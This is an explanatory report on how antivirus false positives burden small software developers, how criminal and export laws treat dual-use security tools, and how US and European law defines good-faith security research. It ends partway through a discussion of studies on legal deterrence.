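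In 2024 the download site MajorGeeks was still explaining false positives to its readers, one of whom had objected when it recommended a NirSoft program that Malwarebytes flagged. Corporal Punishment (2024), the site's pseudonymous writer, conceded that a warning would have been appropriate but said that tools from small developers often struggle to gain recognition as safe.

When antivirus software flags a harmless program, the developer first loses users. Customers who see a virus warning will often delete the program without asking the developer about it, so the developer may never find out how many left. Answering those who do ask takes time. Jitbit describes handling such reports every week, including some about browsers that block its downloads.

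To appeal, a developer has to send the harmless file to each antivirus company that flags it and wait for a correction. Jitbit says the companies don't handle these reports properly and that developers deserve at least a response. A correction may also apply to only one version. If a developer publishes an update every month and six companies flag each one, the developer has to file 72 appeals a year. Large publishers can assign appeals to staff, but someone who maintains a free tool in the evenings has to file them instead of improving the tool.

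In the WinRing0 case, developers also faced the cost of getting a driver signed. A company like MSI can write a new driver or pay to have one approved. The volunteers on Microsoft's list depended on a larger company's offer to share a driver. Until it arrived, they could only tell users to switch off part of their protection or do without the software.

### Which remedies work

Among the ways to reduce false positives, using larger and more varied collections of clean files has the best experimental evidence. When Aghakhani and colleagues added packed harmless programs to the training data, false positives on such programs fell by more than four-fifths. A vendor can also use a clean collection as a list of approved files. AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms can be more common when a product is offline and can't check such a list, which could affect engineers who keep their test machines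 off the network.

Collections of clean files over-represent established publishers unless someone looks for rare software. A vendor that collects what its customers have will get many copies of a popular office program and perhaps none of a new debugger. The packing results suggest that this matters, because a classifier trained on some packers could still fail badly on one missing from its training data. A list of approved files is even narrower because it covers only the exact files someone has already checked.

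Appeals are necessary to correct individual mistakes, but there is little evidence that they prevent new ones. Go is well known and its software is easy to verify, yet each release still set off antivirus alarms. Shared engines make appeals somewhat more efficient, since a correction to Bitdefender's engine should eventually reach the other products that use it, though AV-Comparatives warns that they may receive updates late.

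An appeal does more good if the vendor also fixes the rule that caused the alarm. This takes more work than adding the file to a list of exceptions, and AV-Comparatives writes that even one customer's report can cause a significant amount of engineering and support work. But an exception doesn't prevent false alarms on the developer's next version or on other people's similar programs.

Code signing lets scanners reliably connect a new file with a known publisher, so a company with a good record can keep its reputation when it releases an update, which isn't possible with an unsigned program. *Beyond the Wrapper* found that some machine-learning classifiers rely on certificates, which suggests that signing also helps with them, but the study did not test what happens when a developer starts signing.

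But a signature proves who published a file, not that it is safe. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that malware such as Stuxnet and Flame had valid signatures. With WinRing0, the signed version was the dangerous one, and the cost of signing held back the fix. Signing also favours established publishers more directly than any of the other remedies, because it costs money and a new certificate has no track record.

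Antivirus companies can label risky but legitimate software separately from malware without harming its developers. Many have a category for "potentially unwanted" programs, and Malwarebytes has a more specific one for flawed drivers. *RiskWare.WinRing0.VulnDriver*, from its business security brand ThreatDown, describes these drivers as legitimate and not necessarily malicious, but open to abuse by attackers. A user who reads this can sensibly decide whether to keep the driver.

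The label makes less difference if the scanner blocks the program anyway. Defender's first label for WinRing0 was accurate, but Hollister's fans still stopped working properly. A vague label may not help much either. In March 2026, Panda labeled 52 of its 54 false alarms "Suspicious", but AV-Comparatives still counted them because the files were clean. AV-Comparatives would prefer products to explain each detection clearly and let users choose what to filter. There is no good evidence yet on whether users keep a harmless program more often when its label is milder.

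Independent tests give vendors a commercial reason to avoid false alarms. A product could detect every piece of malware by flagging every file, so a test that measured only detection would give it a perfect score. AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises more than ten false alarms, and in March 2026 it did this to eight products. F-Secure and TotalAV missed only two malware samples out of 10,000, the fewest in the test, but did not receive the top award because of their 19 false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) applied a similar penalty.

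These penalties plausibly reduce false alarms, and the lower total in March fits that, but nobody has separated their effect from that of better classifiers or easier test files. K7 went from 8 false alarms to 24 under the same system, so the incentive does not always work.

Which developers benefit from false-alarm testing depends on the files and websites tested. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes a check for wrongly blocked websites that uses several hundred popular sites. A vendor could do well on it and still block every small developer's site. AV-Comparatives helps small publishers more, since it doesn't excuse a false alarm just because the file is rare.

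The VB100 certification test covers much more software. According to Emsisoft (2026), an antivirus company that passed it in March, the test includes 100,000 legitimate program files, some widely used and some less so, and a product with too many false positives fails. Emsisoft had none. If the files were a random sample, that result would be good evidence that the true rate for software of that kind is below about 0.003%. It would be much weaker evidence about drivers or debuggers, which may make up only a small part of the sample, and no evidence about a tool that its author has just compiled for the first time.

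## How do laws and export rules treat tools that serve both defence and attack?

Criminal laws mostly define an attack tool by its purpose, while the main international export rule defines it by what it does. Both kinds of rule alarmed security researchers. A German court later narrowed that country's criminal law, and the governments behind the export rule amended it.

### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

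The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to punish people who break into computers, intercept or damage data, or seriously hinder a system's operation. Article 6, as published in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), also requires them to make it a crime to produce, sell, import, distribute or possess a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" one of those offences. The person must act "intentionally and without right" and intend the program to be used for an offence.

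Paragraph 2 rules out liability for people whose purpose is lawful, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Members can also opt out of most of the article, though all must ban the sale and distribution of stolen passwords and similar access data.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* records a long debate over the word "primarily". The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove such a purpose. They also rejected covering every program and letting the user's intent decide. Their compromise covers programs "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for an offence, and they expected this condition alone to exclude most dual-use tools.

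A prosecutor therefore has to prove both that the tool is of the kind the law covers and that the person intended an offence. A kernel debugger is not that kind of tool, whoever uses it. A captured virus probably is, but an analyst who keeps it for study does not intend to commit an offence. According to the Council of Europe, the intent must also be direct, so it isn't enough that the maker foresaw some misuse.

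The treaty gives no way to measure "primarily". An administrator runs a password cracker to find weak staff passwords, and an intruder runs the same program to break in. An "objective" examination of the code therefore cannot settle which use is the main one. National legislators had to decide what other evidence would count.

### Intention and belief in British law

The United Kingdom largely avoided the problem of defining the tool. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, applies to any "article". UNODC's *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence* gives the statutory definition, which includes "any program or data held in electronic form" and so covers debuggers as well as viruses.

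Liability depends on the person's state of mind. The current text, *Computer misuse offences*, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intending it for computer misuse, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. It is also a crime to obtain an article intending to use it for computer misuse or to supply it for that purpose. The 2006 wording, in *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, covered obtaining only with a view to supply. Parliament later extended the offence to people who obtain a tool for their own attacks. The section needs no separate exclusion for authorised testing, because breaking into a system with its owner's permission is not computer misuse.

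The rule on belief matters most to honest researchers, since they may publish a tool knowing that criminals will read about it too. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, requires that the supplier believed, not just suspected, that the tool was likely to be used to commit an offence. The Act itself does not define "likely", so prosecutors look at what the tool can do and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. They would view sending it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals more favourably than posting it openly.

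The guidance also lists five questions for judging whether misuse was likely:

- Did someone develop the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence?
- Is it on sale widely, through legitimate commercial channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial installation base?
- How does the context of the offence compare with the article's original purpose?

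A newly released tool has no sales, users or installations, so the three questions about these would get the answer "no" for both a new hypervisor debugger and a new rootkit. An antivirus reputation check has the same weakness, and the answers may never improve for a free tool for a rare device. Design notes, tests and correspondence can help an honest author with the remaining question, which is why someone developed the tool. That question is oddly worded, though, because a tool made *primarily* for crime need not have crime as its *sole* purpose, and the treaty's drafters had rejected a test of exclusive purpose as too hard to prove.

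Novelty also gives the author some legal protection, because it is hard to show that a supplier believed misuse was likely if nobody has yet misused the tool. The legal risk may be greater a year later, when the author has read reports of break-ins that used it and the tool still has only eighty legitimate users.

Prosecutors have an easier case when the accused has also attacked someone. Lewys Martin, whose sentence the Crown Prosecution Service cites, pleaded guilty under section 3A and three other sections over attacks whose targets included the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. His attacks were strong evidence of what he wanted his tools for. A researcher who has only published code leaves much less evidence of either good or bad intent.

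### Purpose and suitability in German law

German law, like the treaty, limits the offence to certain tools, but it words the limit differently. Section 202c of its Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose "purpose" is to commit such an offence.

The government at first explained that a program would be covered even if committing an offence was only one of its objective purposes. Read literally, that could have covered much of a penetration tester's equipment. When the upper house, the Bundesrat, objected that the section was very broad, the government replied that it did not cover dual-use tools. Parliament's legal committee added that courts should interpret "purpose" in line with Article 6 of the treaty, but the section itself included none of these explanations.

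In September 2007 the magazine TecChannel tested the new law by filing a criminal complaint against Germany's federal agency for information security. The agency had promoted John the Ripper, a well-known password cracker, according to *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a commentary on the case by the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte.

Three people also took the section to Germany's Constitutional Court. One managed a penetration-testing company that used both analysis tools and malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students security tools, including nmap, which maps the machines and services on a network. He had heard of students misusing the tools and assumed that a few did. The third used nmap on his own Linux computer. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation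 in which someone uses it. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German society for computer science, agreed that programs typically have no single, technically definable purpose.

In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht dismissed the complaints as inadmissible because the section did not apply to the work the three men described. The court had to interpret the section to reach that result.

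The court started from the ordinary meaning of *Zweck*, the German word for purpose, citing three reference works, including the Grimm brothers' dictionary, to show that a purpose is what somebody intends to achieve. A program can be suitable for a crime, even especially suitable, without anybody intending one. Legislators had expressly made suitability the test elsewhere in the Criminal Code, such as in the section on equipment for forging money, but had not done so here. The parliamentary record also supported this reading. Punishing people for owning merely suitable programs would therefore extend the section beyond its wording, which the German constitution forbids in criminal law.

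The court held that the relevant purpose is that of the person who developed or modified the program. That person's intention must also be visible, whether in the program's design or in advertising and distribution clearly aimed at illegal use. On this reading, the section does not cover nmap, no matter how many attackers use it.

The malware from hacker forums was different, because someone had probably written it for crime. The testing company could still use it, since its clients had agreed to the tests and the company was therefore not preparing unauthorised access, even if other visitors to the forums were criminals. The court suggested that testers keep full records of their procedures and their clients' permission.

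Passing malware on is riskier. The court worked from the prevailing view among legal scholars that a person has sufficient intent if they expect misuse and accept it. That is a lower standard than the direct intent in the Council of Europe's explanation of the treaty. Posting malware freely on the internet could support a finding that the person expected and accepted misuse. A researcher who publishes a captured sample for others to study may therefore be at risk, while one who writes an original scanner is safe even if criminals later use it.

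The German reading is more favourable to an unfamiliar tool than the British questions are, because a program can have a lawful purpose before anyone uses it. It also gives the Berlin professor a clearer answer, since he was safe in Germany without having to calculate the likelihood of misuse. Suppose he hands a tool to 100 students and each has an independent 2% chance of misusing it. Any one student will very probably not misuse it, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Section 3A does not specify which of these figures matters when a court decides whether misuse was "likely".

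But evidence of purpose can be easy to fake. The court took the professor's description of his programs as "security analysis tools" as one sign of a legitimate purpose. Criminals can describe their products the same way. That is presumably why the court also mentioned design, marketing and distribution, and left the ordinary courts to weigh them case by case.

### The export rule on "intrusion software"

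Criminal courts can acquit a researcher who meant no harm, but export rules may require a licence even from honest exporters. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries agrees on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each member controls their export under its own law. In December 2013 the members, then 41, added rules on "intrusion software". The rules were meant to protect activists and dissidents from government surveillance.

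*Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) quotes the arrangement's definition of intrusion software, which covered software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software also had to extract or alter data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it would run instructions from outside. A note excluded hypervisors, debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

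Intrusion software itself needed no licence, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging malware and details of flaws. The controls covered systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. A researcher could send an exploit to a colleague abroad without a licence, but might need one to send a program that produced exploits.

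Privacy International wanted surveillance exports controlled, but its *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* warned that the wording had to cover a targeted product and its variants without accidentally covering anything else.

Bratus and his co-authors argued that the wording failed this test because the definition described basic operations, while its exclusions named finished products such as debuggers. A debugger contains a component that interrupts another program and diverts it to new instructions. If a programmer distributes that component without the debugger's user interface, a judge might decide that it is no longer a debugger.

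Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites Windows functions in memory so that other code runs when a program calls them. Programmers use this technique, called hooking, to debug software, measure its performance and repair old programs whose makers provided no way to update them. Malware authors use Detours too.

Defeating "protective countermeasures" can also be routine work. Operating systems load code at randomised addresses so that attackers cannot predict where it will be. An engineer repairing a running server uses a tool that scans the memory to find that code, which in a sense defeats the randomisation.

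The researchers found the controls on generating and operating intrusion software no clearer. Programmers move work from hand-written code into libraries and then into tools that write the code for them. At some point, an uncontrolled program would become a controlled one, and the rule did not make clear where. The rule could also hold back defence. In return-oriented programming, an attacker strings together fragments of code that are already on the target machine. Early defences did not account for how far attackers could automate the search for fragments. Researchers then built software that automated the whole process, and the control list would have covered it. Bratus and colleagues write that defenders had no proper yardstick for their systems until this software existed.

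The researchers go too far in concluding that all innovative software is, in the long run, intrusion software, because they ignore the words "specially designed". An ordinary program loader changes what other programs execute, but nobody designs it to escape detection or defeat protections. Their objection is stronger for tools like the memory scanner, which has to get past a protection to work, and for new kinds of tool that the list of exclusions does not name. Hypervisors and debuggers were on that list because they were already familiar in 2013.

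### Objections, amendments and the US exception

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls on dual-use goods, proposed its version of the rule in May 2015. The Christian Science Monitor reported that technology for communicating with intrusion software would need a licence. Clif Burns, an export lawyer, told the paper that export rules don't usually cause "this much confusion".

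Security researchers objected at once. In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), Sergey Bratus, who taught computer science at Dartmouth College, said that "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities" and compared them to physicists' experiments. He said he could not claim a flaw was real without a working exploit. A blog post, *Why changes to Wassenaar make* (2015), warned that the controls could split the public research community along national lines and stop researchers from sharing attack tools they had found on compromised machines. In a formal comment that July, Bratus (2015) told BIS that its FAQ had left the proposal as broad and vague as before.

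After companies, academics and members of Congress complained, the United States went back to its Wassenaar partners, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*. The 2015 proposal never took effect, so its critics' predictions of damage were never tested.

In 2017 the Wassenaar members made three changes to the controls:

- They added the phrase "command and control", to aim the rule better at tools for directing malicious software.
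- They exempted technical knowledge that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- They exempted products that only provide basic software updates. DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule* (2021) adds that a system administrator must have authorised the update, and that it must not turn the product into intrusion software.

These changes narrowed what needed a licence without rewriting the definition of intrusion software that Bratus had criticised. The new exemptions also depend on who the researcher shares a flaw with. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) quotes the US legal definition of vulnerability disclosure, which covers finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". A researcher who reports a firmware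 flaw to the manufacturer is clearly covered, but one who discusses it with a fellow enthusiast abroad, who has no power to fix it, may not be.

BIS brought the amended controls into US law in October 2021, nearly eight years after Wassenaar first adopted them, and completed the rule in May 2022. BIS also created an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). WorldECR (2022) quotes BIS as saying that ACE authorises exports of the controlled items to most destinations, except in certain circumstances.

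Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the exception does not apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The US rule therefore covers tools based on what they do, but allows most exports unless there is reason to expect unauthorised use.

ACE was still in the regulations on 6 August 2026, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, announced another update to the underlying lists in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) dates the new lists to 5 December 2025.

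### What a tool does and what it is for

A rule based on what software does is attractive because an official can apply it by examining the program, without guessing the author's intent, and the result doesn't depend on who owns a copy. Wassenaar's drafters wanted a definition of this kind.

*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) argues that the Arrangement's definition of intrusion software still depends on intent, because a program has no "standard" execution path that an examiner can read from its code. The most frequent path can't be the standard, because good software also handles rare conditions correctly, and some features lie unused for years before an attacker or an ordinary user needs them. The only other standard is what the programmers meant the software to do. An intrusion is then anything that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend,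 which also describes many repairs. The definition therefore relies on the intent of the people who wrote the *target*, who may discover what they meant only after an attack.

A rule based on purpose can treat the same code differently for different people, as it should. But the code alone doesn't show its purpose, so courts infer it from messages, payments, advertising and past conduct, often months after the event, and a person under suspicion has a strong reason to lie about it. Meanwhile, an honest developer may have to work without knowing how a prosecutor would see the tool. The Chaos Computer Club told the German court that section 202c had caused this kind of uncertainty among companies and researchers, while criminals could still get malware from abroad.

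The three rules also differ in whose purpose or knowledge counts. Under section 202c, the developer's purpose decides whether a program is an attack tool. Under section 3A, a supplier's belief about future users can be enough for an offence, and ACE depends on what an exporter has reason to know about those users. The table applies the three approaches to some borderline cases. The answers are probable readings, since no court has ruled on most of these cases.

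| Case | Section 202c, as read in 2009 | Section 3A | Wassenaar's 2013 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lecturer gives students a network scanner | Not an attack tool | Offence only if the lecturer believes misuse is likely | Probably not intrusion software |
| A tester obtains criminals' malware for an authorised test | Attack tool, but no offence | No offence | Malware itself needs no licence |
| An engineer publishes a new tool for repairing running programs | Not an attack tool | Offence only if the engineer intends misuse or believes it is likely | Arguably intrusion software, so tools that generate or operate it may need a licence |
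| A researcher sends an exploit generator to a colleague abroad | Not an attack tool if built for research | Offence only if the researcher intends misuse or believes it is likely | Controlled |

The criminal laws do not punish honest people in any of the four cases, if a court believes them. The wording of the export rules causes the most difficulty for the engineer and the researcher, whose tools are new or automate something that others do by hand.

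Revisiting the Wassenaar debate, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) still found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously. More precise technical wording would not remove all of them, because the same memory scan can be used to repair a system or break into it. The owner's permission distinguishes the two uses better, and the treaty, the German decision and ACE all refer to authorisation. But permission is easiest to prove when a client has hired a tester for a particular system. Someone who writes a general-purpose tool has no such client and cannot get permission in advance from the owner of every machine it might run on.

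## How does the law decide who is a good-faith security researcher?

Most computer-crime laws punish people for getting into a system without permission. A tester with a contract has written permission, but an independent researcher often has none because nobody hired them. If such a researcher finds a flaw by accessing data that should have been protected, they have done the same thing as an intruder, at least until they report it. To protect these researchers, legislators and prosecutors have to define good faith by something other than permission.

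A researcher's legal risks depend partly on who owns the computer. An engineer studying their own router can authorise the access, so the risk comes mainly from copyright law, if the firmware is locked, and from the licence agreement. A researcher who probes the manufacturer's cloud service is using someone else's computers, so computer-crime law applies directly. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats computer crime, copyright and contract as separate risks. Research that is safe under one of these laws may still break another.

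### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and, in several of its offences, to "exceed authorized access". It also lets some victims sue for damages. The Act contains no exemption for research.

For years, federal prosecutors read the second phrase broadly. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had valid access, but only for police work, and the government argued that breaking this rule made the search a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 in June 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarises the holding: a person who may obtain information for some purposes does not violate the Act by obtaining it for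 others.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. A person either can or cannot access a system, or an area within it. She wrote that the government's reading could make millions of ordinary people criminals for breaking computer-use policies.

The decision helps researchers whose only offence is breaking a website's rules for using pages that are open to them, for instance by collecting data automatically. It does less for people who look for security flaws, since they often have to show that a closed gate can be opened. The decision also doesn't fully define a gate. The law firm Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not state how a wrongdoer must get past one. A password is clearly a gate, but a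 contract clause may or may not be.

Suppose a customer of an online shop suspects that a small change to a web request would bring up another customer's orders. They could confirm this by accessing that customer's account, but the Justice Department gives a very similar example of conduct it may still prosecute. They can avoid the problem by creating two accounts and trying to view one's orders from the other, although not every flaw can be tested this way.

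### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department directed its prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The instruction is in the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors. The definition has three parts:

- The person accesses a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
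- They do so "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
- They use what they learn "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them.

"Solely" is stricter than "primarily". A researcher may also use the results for a conference talk or to win clients, as long as the main use is to improve security, but the access itself is supposed to have no other purpose. The manual doesn't explain how this applies to someone who hopes for a bug bounty, a reward that many companies pay for reports of flaws. It would be strange, though, if accepting a company's own offer counted as bad faith.

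The definition does not mention qualifications or an employer, so a hobbyist can meet it as easily as a professor. It also does not require the owner's permission or a report to the manufacturer, although a researcher who told nobody about a flaw would struggle to show that they had used the knowledge to improve security.

In *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the Justice Department warned that claiming to do research does not protect people acting in bad faith. The department's manual gives the example of someone who looks for security holes to extort the owners. An extortionist and an honest researcher may find the same hole by the same steps and differ only in what they write to the owner afterwards. Much of the evidence of good faith therefore appears after the access, and prosecutors can examine it because they judge a case months later.

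Another part of the manual can count against researchers with original methods. Prosecutors should consider whether a case calls for extra deterrence, and one listed reason is the "use of a novel or sophisticated technique", which can also describe legitimate research. The prosecutor should still decline the case if the evidence shows good faith, but if the evidence of intent is thin, the novelty of the work becomes a reason to charge. Dated notes and prompt reports therefore matter more for these researchers than for someone running a standard scanner.

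The policy also settles some questions for federal prosecutors that the Supreme Court left open. They will normally treat part of a computer as off limits only if its code or configuration blocks access. Lying on a dating profile or using a false name on a social network breaks the site's terms, but the Department will not argue that this automatically ends the user's authorisation. The policy makes a narrow exception for contracts that forbid someone to access particular files or accounts in all circumstances. A company can also withdraw permission by sending a clear written demand to stop, and prosecutors will treat any later access as unauthorised.

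A researcher cannot enforce the policy in court because, according to the manual, it creates no legal rights. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that the policy has no effect on civil cases, so a company can still sue a researcher whom the government would not charge. Nor does the policy bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer-crime laws. A later administration could also rewrite it without Congress's approval. *Van Buren* offers stronger protection where it applies, because it interprets the Act itself and therefore also covers civil suits under the Act.

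Some research also involves deception, such as setting up accounts for invented people to see how a platform treats them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) reports that the older risks under the CFAA and copyright law have become better understood and in some respects much smaller. Fraud law is a separate problem for research that uses deception, and the CFAA charging policy does not cover it.

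### Copyright and locked devices

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was thinking of films and music, but firmware is also copyrighted, so an engineer who gets past a lock to read the firmware of their own device may break the law without illegally copying anything. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, in which researchers at Princeton, threatened under the DMCA, withdrew a paper that a conference had already accepted.

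Congress included an exception for security testing in section 1201(j). It applies only if the tester has authorisation from the computer's owner or operator and breaks no other law, including the CFAA. Courts also consider whether the tester used the results solely to promote the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. These terms suit a hired tester but are of little use to a researcher testing someone else's system uninvited. Section 1201(g), an exception for encryption research, is one of the few parts of US law on security research that let courts consider credentials, in this case whether the person is studying, employed, trained or experienced in the field.

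Most independent researchers rely instead on a temporary exemption. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office. The head of the office recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that the legal conditions are more likely than not to be met (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). People who want an exemption therefore need evidence that the ban is stopping lawful work.

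The Librarian granted narrow exemptions for testing security flaws in copy-protected compact discs in 2006 and in video games on personal computers in 2010. A much broader exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015. It covered consumer devices, motor vehicles and some medical devices, most of it took effect only a year later, and researchers had to work in a "controlled environment". Later reviews relaxed it:

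- In 2018 the Librarian removed the limit to particular kinds of device. The setting still had to be designed to avoid harm, but it no longer had to be "controlled".
- In 2021 the Librarian dropped the condition that the research break no other law.

Before the second change, a researcher who violated the CFAA, or perhaps some minor regulation, also lost the copyright exemption. Researchers can still be liable under the other law, but they no longer lose the exemption as a result. The Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith research, which now guides criminal prosecutors, comes from the Copyright Office's recommendation in the same review.

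The exemption lets researchers test a device they acquired lawfully, but they need the owner's or operator's authorisation to test other computers. It covers only bypassing a digital lock. Section 1201 separately restricts the distribution of tools for doing so, and the reviews held every three years cannot lift that restriction.

In 2024 researchers asked the Copyright Office for a new exemption from section 1201 to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The Office refused (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was not a judgement on its merits. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, describes the same decision as a clarification that the Hacking Policy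 Council, an industry group, had repeatedly requested. Researchers don't need an exemption for common techniques that section 1201 never prohibited. An exemption also would not have stopped an AI company from closing a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use, which is a matter of contract.

In the review now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions, it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn serious opposition (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). If the Librarian follows the recommendation, the exemption for security research should continue from October 2027 to October 2030. Supporters of new or wider exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

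### Safe harbours in Europe

Belgium and Portugal protect security researchers by statute. Belgium has had a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions, since February 2023, and the current version is in its cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024. Researchers may look for flaws without the owner's consent if they do not intend to defraud or harm anyone and do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw. They must send the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre a first notice within 24 hours of discovering the flaw and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish details without the centre's agreement.

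Portugal amended its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025. To count as acting in good faith, a researcher must aim only to find flaws they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. The researcher may not earn anything from the work beyond their normal professional pay. The law also forbids some techniques, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so others cannot use it), and sets a deadline for deleting any data the researcher obtained.

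Germany nearly adopted a similar rule. In November 2024 its Justice Ministry published a draft that would have treated access as authorised if the person meant to find and report a flaw and the access was necessary to do so. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft did not become law. The parties that formed the next government promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to create legal certainty for security research. The Constitutional Court's 2009 decision on attack tools doesn't settle whether access is authorised, because a researcher can use a lawful tool to enter a system without permission.

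The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for research on a system without its owner's permission. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post by the advocacy group disclose.io, reports that the government committed in late 2025 to revising the Act, but the group still described the reform as open in mid-2026. Until Parliament changes the Act, a prosecutor may decide not to charge a researcher who acted in good faith, but good faith alone does not make unauthorised access lawful.

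| Rule | Purpose | Avoiding harm | Reporting | Owner's consent | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy, 2022 | Only good-faith testing or repair of flaws | Conduct designed to avoid harm | No fixed duty, but main use of findings must be security | Not needed | Not needed |
| US copyright exemption | Only good-faith security research | Setting designed to avoid harm | No fixed duty, but main use of findings must be security | Not needed for a lawfully acquired device; needed for other computers | Not needed |
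| Belgium | No intent to defraud or harm | Only necessary and proportionate steps | Owner and national centre, starting within 24 hours | Generally not needed | Not needed |
| Portugal | Only finding and disclosing flaws; no extra profit | Only necessary steps; some techniques forbidden | Owner and national centre, immediately | Not needed | Not needed |
| German draft, 2024 (not enacted) | Intent to find and report a flaw | Only necessary steps | Must intend to tell the operator, the maker or the federal security agency | Not needed | Not needed |

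All five depend on what the person did and why, not on who the person is. Amateurs, and people in unusual fields who have no recognised qualification, can therefore count as good-faith researchers.

The European statutes give a researcher something to rely on in court, which the US policy does not, but they also require more of the researcher. Belgium's 24-hour deadline, which runs from the discovery of the vulnerability, could be difficult to meet in low-level work. A firmware engineer may see a device crash on Monday and need three weeks to work out whether an attacker could use the crash. A prosecutor and the engineer could then disagree about which day the vulnerability was discovered. A careful engineer would send an early notice and correct it later.

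When a manufacturer ignores a report, the Belgian limit on publication still requires the researcher to get the national centre's agreement before publishing. In the United States, a researcher who publishes after being ignored can argue that the warning helps users protect themselves. A national safe harbour also protects researchers only from that country's law. If a researcher in Lisbon tests a service that runs on a server in London, the Portuguese statute does not prevent a British prosecution.

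### Does legal risk deter research?

Two older American studies provide the best-known numbers. Gamero-Garrido and his colleagues studied whether researchers could remove the legal risk by asking for permission. They recruited two academics and two independent researchers with established reputations, and had them write to 75 makers of consumer technology, from printers to drones. The researchers asked each company for permission to test one named product, and mentioned the DMCA in about half of the letters. If a company didn't answer the email, three of the four researchers followed up by registered post.

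Only 36 companies replied. Fifteen gave permission, five refused, and ten began a conversation that produced no decision. The researchers ended the other six exchanges, mostly because the company wanted a telephone call, which the study's design did not allow. Most permissions had conditions. Twelve of the 15 companies that agreed wanted to hear about any flaws before publication, and four wanted editorial control over the report.

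The academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies (39%), compared with 2 of 20 (10%) for the independent researchers. These figures exclude the six ended exchanges and 16 companies that may never have seen the request. Only the independent researchers had contacted those 16 companies.

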